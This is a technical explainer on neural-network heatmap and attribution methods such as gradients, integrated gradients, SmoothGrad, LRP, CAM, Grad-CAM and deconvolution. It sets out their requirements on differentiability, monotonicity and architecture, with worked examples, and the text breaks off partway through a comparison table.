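# Which neural networks each heatmap method can explain: requirements on differentiability, monotonicity and architecture

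## What is a heatmap method, and which properties of a network matter to it?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph stored as a grid of pixel values, and computes a number called the class score for each class. The higher the score for "scooter", the more the network favours that label. A last step usually turns the scores into probabilities. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the score before that step, called the logit, as the quantity to explain.

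A heatmap gives each input of the network, such as a pixel, a score for its part in one such prediction. When the inputs are pixels, software can draw the scores as a picture the size of the original. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, computed heatmaps for other kinds of input. They used a detector of Android malware, where an input may be a permission that an app requests, and a network that flags vulnerabilities in source code. They define the result as a vector r = (r₁, …, r_d) with one entry for each of the d inputs, positive where the input counts towards the prediction and negative where it counts against it.

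Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute such a vector, and most of them make assumptions about the network's parts.

### Units, pooling and the backward pass

The networks in question consist of layers of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products and usually adds a constant, the bias b. The total is the unit's pre-activation:

z = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + b

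The unit then applies an activation function g and outputs g(z), which becomes an input to units in the next layer. Each product zᵢ = xᵢwᵢ is the contribution of input i. Training sets the weights and biases, while the network's designer chooses g.

Suppose a unit has two inputs, with weights (1, −0.5) and no bias. For input A, (2, 1), the contributions are 2 and −0.5, so the pre-activation z is 1.5. For input B, (1, 6), they are 1 and −3, so z = −2. If g is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise, the unit outputs 1.5 for A and 0 for B.

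Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, apply the same small set of weights (a filter) at every position of the image. Many contain pooling layers, which shrink the resulting grid of values by replacing each small patch with a single value. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in the patch, and sum-pooling adds the values up.

To classify an image, the network computes its layers in order from the pixels to the class score. Many heatmap methods then make a backward pass, carrying a signal from the class score down through the layers until every input has a value. Training also uses a backward pass, called backpropagation, to compute derivatives. The heatmap methods differ in the rule they use to pass the signal through each unit and each pooling layer, so the shape of g matters. It does not matter for methods without a backward pass, such as occlusion, which covers part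 of the image and records how far the class score drops.

### Continuity, slope, monotonicity and additive structure

A function g is *continuous* if its output has no jumps, so a small enough change in z changes g(z) by as little as one likes. It is *differentiable* at a point z if it has one definite slope there, meaning that (g(z + h) − g(z))/h approaches the same value as h shrinks to zero from either side. ReLU is not differentiable at z = 0, where the slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. This matters little in practice, because software assigns a slope there (usually 0). ReLU is still *differentiable almost everywhere*, which means that the points where it has no derivative form a set of zero volume.

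Differentiability almost everywhere is not enough for a gradient method, which also needs derivatives that are not zero nearly everywhere. For example, a step unit, whose output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, is differentiable everywhere except at the threshold. But its derivative is zero at all those points, so the heatmap would be all zeros and therefore useless.

A unit is *monotonic* if its output never falls when its pre-activation z rises. The output may stay flat, as ReLU's does for negative z. Raising an input with a negative weight, such as x₂ in the example unit, can still lower the output of a monotonic unit because it lowers z. Increasing a contribution, however, can never lower the output unless the unit is non-monotonic, like GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. For input B, GELU outputs −0.046. Raising x₁ from 1 to 2 raises z from −2 to −1, because x₁ has a positive weight,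 but the output drops to −0.159.

Two more properties come from *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), which introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of rules that share the class score backwards among the units of each layer. The first is that the activation function *g* satisfies *g(0) = 0*. If a unit has no bias and the contributions of its inputs cancel, such a function outputs 0, so there is no output to share among the inputs. A sigmoid unit would output 0.5, which no input accounts for.

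The other property is *additive structure*. Bach and colleagues say that their rules apply directly to any unit of the form g(h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …), where each input passes through its own function and the results are combined only by addition. An ordinary unit fits, with hᵢ(xᵢ) = xᵢwᵢ. Max-pooling fits only as a limit, because the maximum of non-negative values is what the p-th root of the mean of their p-th powers approaches as p grows without bound. Local normalisation, which rescales a value by the size of its neighbours, does not fit, so Bach and colleagues use an approximation for it.

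The table applies these definitions to common functions. σ stands for the sigmoid and Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The last column gives the output of the example unit for inputs A and B, except for max-pooling, where it gives the larger of the two raw inputs.

| Function | Output | Continuous | Differentiable | Monotonic | g(0) = 0 | Additive structure | A; B |
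|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 if z > 0, else 0 | no | except at 0; slope 0 elsewhere | yes | by convention | yes | 1; 0 |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | yes | except at 0 | yes | yes | yes | 1.5; 0 |
| Leaky ReLU | z if z > 0, else 0.01z | yes | except at 0 | yes | yes | yes | 1.5; −0.02 |
| tanh | tanh(z) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.905; −0.964 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | yes | yes | yes | no (0.5) | yes | 0.818; 0.119 |
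| Softplus | ln(1 + eᶻ) | yes | yes | yes | no (0.69) | yes | 1.701; 0.127 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 1.400; −0.046 |
| SiLU | z·σ(z) | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 1.226; −0.238 |
| Max-pooling | largest input | yes | except at ties | yes, in each input | yes, if all inputs are 0 | only as a limit | 2; 6 |

GELU and SiLU are exceptions because they are not monotonic, and they matter because designers of transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, often choose them. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who proposed GELU in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016), call it non-monotonic and suggest that this may help it approximate complicated functions. The dip is shallow, as GELU falls to about −0.17 at z ≈ −0.75 and then rises, while SiLU has a minimum of about −0.28. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026)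 calculates that GELU's slope has a minimum of −0.128 at z = −√2 and a maximum of 1.128 at z = √2.

Swish is the family of functions z·σ(βz), and SiLU is the member with β = 1. The approximation of GELU given in *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), z·σ(1.702z), also belongs to this family. GELU itself does not, although *Zorro* (2024) loosely treats it as a special case of Swish.

An activation function's published labels are also worth checking against its formula. *Activation Functions in Deep Learning* (2021), which classifies functions as monotonic, smooth or bounded, lists SELU as smooth. But SELU is a scaled straight line above zero and an exponential curve below it. With its usual constants, the slope drops from about 1.76 just below zero to 1.05 just above, so SELU has a kink at zero, as ReLU does.

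### What Samek and colleagues said each method needs

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015), a preprint from the group behind LRP, gives an early side-by-side statement of requirements. It compares three heatmap methods and notes which networks each one suits. The journal version (2016), which has the same title and was printed in November 2017, repeats the statement almost word for word.

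- Sensitivity analysis, whose heatmap consists of the derivatives of the class score with respect to the inputs, applies to "generic architectures with differentiable units".
- Deconvolution runs a convolutional network backwards through transposed filters and rectification. Zeiler and Fergus designed it for networks with max-pooling and ReLU, though Samek and colleagues add that one could in principle adapt it to others.
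- LRP uses no gradients, and Samek and colleagues conclude that it therefore applies to generic architectures, "including nets with non-continuous units".

The first requirement, differentiability, is stricter than necessary. ReLU is not differentiable at zero, yet Samek and colleagues ran sensitivity analysis without trouble on the two ReLU networks in the main experiments. What they needed is closer to "differentiable almost everywhere, with slopes that are not mostly zero". The second requirement describes what Zeiler and Fergus had in mind, and does not by itself show how deconvolution behaves on other networks.

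A page or so before the comparison, Samek and colleagues define the networks they have in mind "throughout the paper" as having a "nonlinear monotonously increasing" activation function. This is compatible with their claim about LRP and non-continuous units, because a step unit jumps but never decreases and so satisfies the definition. GELU is continuous but decreases for some inputs, so the definition excludes it. In the introduction, however, they go beyond this definition and call LRP applicable to "arbitrary types of neural unit activities", which would include GELU.

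The 2015 paper that introduced LRP is uneven in the same way. Bach and colleagues promise in the introduction to cover "arbitrary continuous neurons", and a few pages later they extend the claim to non-continuous ones. They reason that LRP divides a unit's relevance (its share of the class score) among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, and the activation function g does not appear in those proportions. The algebra is correct, but it shows only that one can calculate the shares for any g, not that the shares mean anything. Bach and colleagues' argument that contributions are a sensible measure of each input's part is about tanh and ReLU, which they note are both monotonic with g(0) = 0.

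Later work pulls in both directions. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) repeats the broad version, that LRP suits general network structures and does not rely on gradients. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, attach conditions to individual rules instead. The rule LRP-γ needs positive inputs and a function that turns negative pre-activations into zero, as ReLU does. For the simpler rules LRP-0 and LRP-ε they ask only that g preserve the sign of z, and they name tanh, leaky ReLU and GELU as examples. Monotonicity has dropped out of the condition altogether. (Sigmoid and softplus fail the new test, since they give positive outputs for negative z.)

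None of this is based on experiments with unusual units. The networks in the main comparison of Samek and colleagues consist of convolutions, ReLU, local normalisation, max-pooling and fully connected layers. None of these units is discontinuous or non-monotonic. Only the normalisation layers fit the assumptions of LRP poorly, because they lack additive structure. The 2015 claim about non-continuous units was therefore based on a reading of the formula, and the journal version did not add a test of it.

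### Four meanings of "applicable"

Much of the disagreement goes away once one asks what "applicable" means. Authors use it for at least four different things.

In the weakest sense, a method can explain a network if one can compute a heatmap at all. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, uses this sense. Occlusion works on any network, even one behind a web service whose code is secret. Integrated gradients (IG), which adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one, needs access to the gradient. LRP needs a network that consists of standard layers in sequence, or that someone can convert into one. The review also considers speed. On VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, LRP produced 204 explanations per second, against 5.8 for IG and 2.4 for occlusion. Warnecke and colleagues sort methods by architecture. In their table, LRP covers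 fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, while deconvolution lacks a tick for recurrent ones. Such a table is handy, but readers can infer little about a network's activation functions from the name of its architecture.

The basic LRP rule can break down even on a supported network because it divides each contribution by z. If the example unit receives the input (1, 2), the contributions are 1 and −1, so z is 0 and the shares are undefined. Near such a point, the shares are enormous. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) describes relevance scores exploding under this rule and calls the rule "mathematically unusable" when that happens.

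A second meaning is that the method determines a single heatmap. LRP in its general form does not, so one has to name a specific rule to get a single answer. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, chiefly conservation, which requires the relevance scores to sum to the same total in every layer, and they point out that many solutions may satisfy these constraints. Their counterexample also applies to the ReLU unit with input A, whose output is 1.5. Sharing that output in proportion to the contributions gives the inputs scores of 2 and −0.5, while sharing it in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions gives 1.2 and 0.3. Both pairs sum to 1.5, but the second input counts against the output in the first pair and for it in the second.

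IG has the same problem with its baseline, the reference input that represents the absence of information. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0) the inputs score ½ each, and with baseline (1, 0) they score 0 and 1, and neither result is a mistake. They think every attribution method makes assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a heatmap should report the choices behind it.

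Third, a method may run and give a single answer but lose the guarantee that was the reason for choosing it. This guarantee is conservation for LRP and completeness for IG, which means that the scores sum to the output minus the output at the baseline. The usual fix for exploding LRP scores gives up some conservation by adding a small constant ε, with the same sign as z, to the denominator. With ε = 0.5, input A gets scores of 1.5 and −0.375, which sum to 1.125, and the remaining 0.375 of the output is assigned to no input. Samek and colleagues say that they relax conservation to gain numerical stability. In their experiments they set ε to 0.01 and to 100.

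Most users care about the last meaning, accuracy, which means that the scores reflect what the network relied on. The other three do not guarantee it. For input A, the absolute-size rule gives one definite answer, and its scores of 1.2 and 0.3 conserve the total exactly, but they credit the second input with raising an output that it lowered. Accuracy therefore needs its own test. Samek and colleagues devised one in which they overwrite the highest-scoring regions of an image and measure how fast the class score falls. This checks the heatmap against the network's behaviour, not against a person's idea of where the object is. In their example, for a picture of a boat, a heatmap that marks the water behind it may be right if the water's texture helped the network classify the picture.

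## What do gradient-based heatmaps require?

The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the class score f changes when input xᵢ changes slightly and all other inputs stay fixed. The gradient ∇f is the vector of these derivatives for all inputs. Deep learning software already computes gradients for training, so a heatmap built from them takes only a few lines of code. The methods differ in where they evaluate the gradient and what they multiply it by, and these choices determine the requirements on the network.

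### From a derivative to a score for each input

Sensitivity analysis uses the gradient itself as the heatmap. Simonyan and colleagues popularised it for image classifiers in 2013. Some authors keep the sign of each derivative and others take the absolute value, while Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, square it:

Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

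These squares sum to the squared length of the gradient, which has no fixed relation to the class score. Montavon and colleagues therefore say that sensitivity analysis explains a variation of f, not its value. For a car detector, the heatmap marks the pixels that would make the image look more or less like a car if they changed, which are not necessarily the pixels that make it look like a car now. The method needs a derivative only at the actual input, but that derivative has to be informative.

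Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the input:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The ReLU unit from before, with weights (1, −0.5), has gradient (1, −0.5) at input A, (2, 1), so the scores are 2 and −0.5. These are the unit's contributions, and they sum to its output of 1.5. Montavon and colleagues state that for the scores to add up like this for a whole network, f must be piecewise linear and satisfy f(tx) = t·f(x) for every t ≥ 0, so that doubling every pixel value doubles the class score. ReLU networks without biases satisfy this condition, with or without max-pooling. Adding a bias violates it. With a bias of 1, the example unit would output 2.5, but its scores would still sum to 1.5. Curved activation functions also violate the condition. If the unit used GELU instead of ReLU, without a bias, its scores would sum to 1.691 and its output would be 1.400.

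Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, evaluates the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Software approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of its correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. The network has to provide usable gradients along the whole line. If the baseline is a black image, the line includes very dim versions of the photograph, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

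SmoothGrad, from Smilkov and colleagues (2017), averages the gradient over N noisy copies of the input:

R = (1/N) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. SmoothGrad has the same requirements as sensitivity analysis, but they must hold in a neighbourhood of the input, not just at the input itself.

The table applies the four methods to small functions. IG uses a baseline of zero, and SmoothGrad uses σ = 0.1 and a large N.

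| Function | Input | Output | Gradient | Gradient × input | IG | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 1; −0.5 | 2; −0.5 | 2; −0.5 | 1; −0.5 |
| GELU unit | (2, 1) | 1.400 | 1.127; −0.564 | 2.255; −0.564 | 1.866; −0.467 | 1.125; −0.563 |
| max(x₁, x₂) | (1.01, 1) | 1.01 | 1; 0 | 1.01; 0 | 1.01; 0 | 0.53; 0.47 |
| max(x₁, x₂) | (1, 1.01) | 1.01 | 0; 1 | 0; 1.01 | 0; 1.01 | 0.47; 0.53 |
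| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

IG with a zero baseline agrees with gradient times input for the ReLU unit and the maximum because both functions satisfy f(tx) = t·f(x) for t > 0. The gradient of such a function is the same all the way along the line from zero to x, so averaging it changes nothing. A ReLU network without biases also has this property, so IG gives the same result as gradient times input but takes more computation.

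### Why ReLU and max-pooling pass despite their kinks

In a typical network, the gradient exists except at images that give some ReLU an input of exactly zero or produce a tie for the largest value in max-pooling. These images take up zero volume in the space of possible images. For them, the software uses a slope set by convention. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) reports that this slope is 0 for ReLU in the main deep learning libraries, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX.

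Bertoin and colleagues also restate a theorem by Bolte and Pauwels about gradients with respect to a network's weights, the kind used in training. Outside a set of weights with zero volume, backpropagation returns the true gradient no matter which slope the software assigns to ReLU at zero. The theorem also covers max-pooling, because a maximum can be written with ReLUs using 2·max(x, y) = |x − y| + x + y and |x| = ReLU(2x) − x.

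On the sheets themselves, the software can be wrong even where the function is perfectly smooth. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₂

This formula simplifies to x₁, so the true gradient is (1, 0) everywhere. But when x₁ = x₂, both ReLUs receive exactly zero and the software sets their slopes to 0. The computed gradient is then (0, 1), which gives all the credit to x₂, even though f does not depend on x₂.

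In exact arithmetic, such accidents have probability zero during training, but Bertoin and colleagues found that rounding makes them much more common. They trained two copies of a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. One copy used a slope of 0 at zero and the other a slope of 1. The weights stayed identical until step 65, when a unit in the first hidden layer had a pre-activation of exactly zero, and then diverged. The difference disappeared when they repeated the run with 64-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones.

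They then drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a smaller network and checked whether the choice of slope changed the gradient for any mini-batch, a small group of training examples. At 16-bit precision it did for every set of weights, at 32-bit for 40% of them and at 64-bit for none. Few mini-batches were affected (0.05% of cases at 16 bits and 0.0002% at 32), but when the gradient did change at 32 bits, the median difference was 25 times the length of the gradient computed with slope 0. The default slope also worked well in training. In an image classifier without batch normalisation, a layer type that rescales values during training, slopes beyond about 0.1 in size lowered the accuracy.

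These experiments measured gradients with respect to weights, so they are only indirect evidence about heatmaps. They suggest that the convention will rarely matter for a single image, but that 16-bit arithmetic calls for care. The convention can also matter without rounding. If the image format stores black as zero, a first-layer filter without a bias gives a pre-activation of exactly zero on every all-black patch, at any precision, and the conventional slope then blocks the gradient through that unit. Many real images have large areas of exactly the same value, so zero volume is less reassuring for them than for inputs that vary continuously.

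### How a computable gradient can mislead

Montavon and colleagues use the function f = max(x₁, x₂) to show that a heatmap can jump when the prediction does not. The gradient is (1, 0) at the point (1.01, 1) and (0, 1) at (1, 1.01). The two points are almost identical and the output is 1.01 at both, but the whole score moves from x₁ to x₂. Gradient times input jumps in the same way. They saw a similar effect in a real network when they slid a handwritten digit across the image. The class score varied fairly little, but the gradient-based scores for different parts of the image varied strongly.

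The heatmap correctly shows that a tiny change in x₂ at (1.01, 1) has no effect on the output, which is all a derivative measures. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the prediction rests on x₁ alone, because setting x₁ to zero lowers the output only from 1.01 to 1, where x₂ determines it.

IG does not solve the problem, as the table shows. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove that with ReLU or max functions IG may fail to be Lipschitz continuous, so there may be no fixed limit on how fast its scores change as the input changes. They also show that if the gradient changes at a rate of at most L and |∂f/∂xᵢ| never exceeds M, the score of input i changes at a rate of at most M + rᵢL/2, where rᵢ is the width of the range of xᵢ. A network with GELU or softplus units and no max-pooling can meet these conditions on a bounded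 range of inputs, although L may be so large that the limit is of little use. SmoothGrad does better on this example. With σ = 0.1, the noise makes x₁ the larger input about 53% of the time at (1.01, 1), so the scores are 0.53 and 0.47, and they change gradually as the input crosses the line x₁ = x₂.

Saturation causes a different failure. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so sensitivity analysis gives x no credit, even though f would be 0 without it. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 fails as well, because the noise almost never takes x below 1. IG succeeds: the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, exactly the rise in the output. (Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, give the IG score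 for this example as 2, which is a slip.)

Saturation is harder to notice in a sigmoid unit. At z = 10 its slope is still about 0.00005 rather than zero. Software usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it, so the heatmap can look normal even when the derivatives behind it are negligible.

Saturation along the path can affect IG too. In one image classification that Walker and colleagues examine, the class score climbs from 0 to 7.2 within the first fifth of the path and then levels off. They argue that gradients from the level part mostly add noise. Their method multiplies each gradient by how fast the class score is rising at that point. It did better than IG for three common image classifiers on standard tests that insert or delete the highest-scoring pixels. They also state that their method keeps IG's completeness, but their formula doesn't always satisfy it. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x)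 with input 2 and baseline 0, the formula gives a score of 2, although the output rises by only 1.

### Manipulated heatmaps and softplus smoothing

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made heatmaps mislead on purpose. They started with one image, such as a dog, and a target heatmap from another, such as a cat. Then they adjusted the dog image to make this quantity small:

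‖h(x_adv) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖²

Here x is the original image, x_adv the altered one, h the heatmap and g the network's outputs. The first term makes the heatmap resemble the target, the second keeps the outputs close to their original values, and γ sets the balance. Minimising the first term requires a second derivative, which for ReLU is zero wherever it exists. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore used softplus units while searching for the altered images, then tested the finished images on the original ReLU network.

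One attack on VGG-16 used 100 images for each of six heatmap methods, including sensitivity analysis, gradient times input, IG and LRP. The changes to the images were hardly visible, yet the new heatmaps closely resembled the target heatmaps. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the outputs was only about 0.001. The attack gave comparable results on three other architectures and a second set of images.

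Their explanation is geometric. All inputs with the same class score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. In a ReLU network this surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, so a short step over an edge can turn the gradient a long way while the class score stays the same. Softplus with a sharpness parameter β,

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz))

rounds off the edges. For a softplus network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that when one moves along the surface, the direction of the gradient changes by at most βC times the distance travelled, where C depends on the weights. A smaller β therefore tightens the limit.

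Dombrowski and colleagues propose a defence against manipulated heatmaps called β-smoothing. It replaces ReLU with softplus in a copy of the network, sets the softplus parameter β to about 1, and computes the heatmap on the copy. In their tests, lowering β restored the original heatmaps for all six heatmap methods. SmoothGrad was about as robust but needs 10 to 50 backward passes, while β-smoothing needs one. They also prove that, for a single ReLU unit, averaging the gradient over suitable noise gives exactly the gradient of a softplus unit, which helps explain why the two methods perform similarly. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can still target the smoothed heatmap, but with much less success.

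β-smoothing has a price, because it explains a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction. With β = 1, the slope of the example unit drops from 1 to 0.82 for input A and rises from 0 to 0.12 for input B, where the ReLU unit was inactive. Such differences can build up over many layers, so one should at least check that the copy still makes the same prediction.

The manipulated heatmaps for sensitivity analysis were calculated correctly, and the gradient at the altered image does look like the target. The problem is that changes nobody can see are enough to control the gradient. All of the altered images came from a deliberate search, so the experiment does not show how often an ordinary photograph gets a misleading heatmap.

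An attacker can also tamper with the network instead of the image. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) relies on real data occupying only a thin surface within the space of possible inputs. Fixing a function's values on that surface does not constrain its derivatives perpendicular to it. For example, suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal in all real data. Then the functions x₁, x₂ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ make identical predictions on that data, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4). Someone who wants to hide a model's reliance on x₁ could choose the second function, whose gradient with respect to x₁ is zero.

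### When integrated gradients is complete

The main attraction of IG is completeness. To see when it holds, let h(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the class score a fraction t of the way along the path. By the chain rule,

h′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

so the IG scores sum to ∫₀¹ h′(t) dt. Completeness is then the claim that this integral equals h(1) − h(0). For smooth functions that is the fundamental theorem of calculus. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, point out that it also holds for continuous, piecewise-differentiable models such as ReLU networks.

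The exact condition on h is *absolute continuity*. It means that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, over any finite collection of separate intervals with total length below δ, the changes in h add up to less than ε. Roughly speaking, h cannot rise or fall on a set of zero length. A classical theorem of Lebesgue states that h is absolutely continuous exactly when its derivative exists almost everywhere and integrates to the change in h over every stretch of the path. (Without absolute continuity, the total over the whole path could still come out right by luck, if two errors cancelled.)

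Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for functions that are "differentiable almost everywhere", but this condition is too weak. If a function jumps from 0 to 1 halfway along the path, its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the IG attributions sum to 0 even though the output has risen by 1. Step units cause this failure. A footnote in their paper excludes jumps by requiring f to be continuous and its partial derivatives to be discontinuous only on a set of measure zero. Even this is not strictly enough, because the Cantor function is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1 but is flat outside a set of measure zero, so its IG attribution is also 0.

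A trained network is unlikely to be a Cantor function. A network with finitely many ReLU, max-pooling, sigmoid or GELU units has bounded slopes on any path of finite length, so it is absolutely continuous along that path. In practice, the condition therefore rules out jumps, which come from step units, rounding values to a few levels, or a hard choice between branches of the network.

A second gap, which matters more in practice, is that the path is a line with zero volume, so all of it can lie inside the set of kinks. For instance, max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient at any point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The class score along this path is t, which is smooth, but the IG scores depend on how the software breaks ties. They may be (1, 0), (0, 1) or (½, ½), each of which sums to 1. The result is worse for the roundabout version of f = x₁, where software gives IG scores of (0, 1) over the same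 path. These pass the completeness check, but the correct scores are (1, 0). Lundstrom and colleagues rule out such cases in one of their theorems by assuming that almost every path meets the kinks only in a set of measure zero. Shifting the baseline slightly will usually move the path off the kinks.

Lundstrom and colleagues also correct Sundararajan and colleagues' claim that path methods, which generalise IG to other routes from baseline to input, are the only methods with a certain list of desirable properties, including completeness. The proof comes from economics, where the function is a cost to divide among customers and never falls when demand rises, but a network's class score can fall when a pixel gets brighter. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the claim is false for networks as stated. It becomes true for smooth functions if the methods must also give no input a negative score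 when f never decreases as the inputs move from their baseline values to their actual values. Given the assumption about kinks, they extend this result to networks that combine max functions with analytic ones (smooth functions that equal their own power series near each point), which includes networks with ReLU, tanh and SiLU.

In the theory of IG, monotonicity comes up only in the argument that no other method would do as well. IG is complete for non-monotonic networks too. Walker and colleagues misreport Lundstrom and colleagues as saying that completeness holds only if the function never decreases.

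### CAM and Grad-CAM

The last two methods score regions of an image using a late convolutional layer. This layer outputs one feature map per filter, and each map is a small grid of values. Let Aᵏ(p) be the value of map k at position p, and let Z be the number of positions in each map.

Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2016, works only if the network ends in a particular way. Global average pooling must reduce each feature map to its mean, and a single linear layer must turn the means into class scores, using a weight wₖ for each map. The heatmap reuses those weights:

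CAM(p) = Σₖ wₖ · Aᵏ(p)

Suppose two maps have four positions each. The first has 4 at top left, the second has 4 at bottom right, and all other values are zero. Both means are 1, so weights of 1 and −0.5 give a class score of 0.5. The heatmap has 4 at top left and −2 at bottom right, and its mean is also 0.5. In general, the mean of the heatmap equals the class score, apart from any bias in the last layer.

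CAM needs no derivatives, so the units in earlier layers need not be smooth, monotonic or even continuous. But it strictly limits the architecture. For example, VGG-16 ends in three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, so there is no single weight wₖ to reuse. To use CAM, one would have to replace those layers and retrain, and the heatmap would then explain the new network.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues (2017), removes this restriction by replacing the weight with an average derivative:

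αₖ = (1/Z) · Σₚ ∂f/∂Aᵏ(p)

Grad-CAM(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ(p))

On a network that CAM can handle, each derivative equals wₖ/Z, so Grad-CAM gives the CAM heatmap divided by Z, with negative values set to zero. In the example, the top-left position scores 1 and the bottom-right position scores 0. On other networks, Grad-CAM needs derivatives only from the class score back to the chosen layer, so the computation between the pixels and that layer may be discontinuous or have zero slope. From that layer up to the class score, gradients still have their usual weaknesses, including saturation.

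Both methods also need feature maps whose positions correspond to places in the image. The heatmap has the same resolution as these maps, which is 14 × 14 for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 on a standard 224 × 224 image. Software then enlarges the heatmap to the size of the image, so the pixel scores are interpolated on the assumption that each position in the maps reflects the corresponding part of the image.

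Grad-CAM's averaging step can also lose information in networks that CAM could not handle. For example, if a fully connected layer computes the class score as the value of one feature map on the left minus its value on the right, the derivatives are +1 and −1. Their average is 0, so the heatmap is zero everywhere for every image, even though all the derivatives exist and none is zero. This happens because the layer weights the feature map differently at different positions, while Grad-CAM allows only one weight per map.

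## Why do deconvolution and guided backpropagation depend on ReLU and max-pooling?

Deconvolution was first used to study the inside of a network, not to explain its predictions. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know which image patterns make a given unit in a middle layer respond, so they ran the network backwards from that unit to the pixels. The procedure is almost the same as backpropagation, except in how it treats ReLU.

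### The backward pass, step by step

A typical stage of their network filters the values below it, applies ReLU and then max-pools the result. After an ordinary forward pass, Zeiler and Fergus pick one unit, set all other values in its layer to zero, and undo the stages below in reverse order:

1. *Unpooling.* Nothing can fully invert max-pooling, because it discards all but the largest value in each patch. The software therefore records the position of each maximum during the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches. If a patch held the values 1, 5, 0 and 2, the switch points to the second position, and a backward signal of 3 becomes 0, 3, 0, 0.
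2. *Rectification.* The signal passes through a ReLU, which sets its negative values to zero. Zeiler and Fergus reason that the network's own ReLUs keep every feature map from going negative, so a valid reconstruction of a feature map should not go negative either.
3. *Filtering.* The signal passes through the transposed filters. Each input adds up the signals of the units it feeds, times the weights that connect it to them.

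These steps repeat until the signal reaches the pixels. To get a heatmap for a prediction, one starts from the class score instead of a unit in a middle layer.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that backpropagation performs the first and third steps in the same way. Only the second step differs. At a ReLU, backpropagation passes the signal R on only if the unit's pre-activation z was positive. Deconvolution ignores z and passes R on only if R itself is positive. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, passes R on only if both z and R are positive.

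A small network shows the difference:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

The first hidden unit is the example unit from before. If we propagate a signal of 1 back from the output, the signals that arrive at the three ReLUs are 2, 2 and −1 for any input. For input A, (2, 1), the pre-activations are 1.5, −1 and 1. For input B, (1, 6), they are −2, 5 and 6.

| Method | Signals after the ReLUs, input A | Heatmap, input A | Signals after the ReLUs, input B | Heatmap, input B |
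|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2; 0; −1 | 2; −2 | 0; 2; −1 | −2; 1 |
| Deconvolution | 2; 2; 0 | 0; 1 | 2; 2; 0 | 0; 1 |
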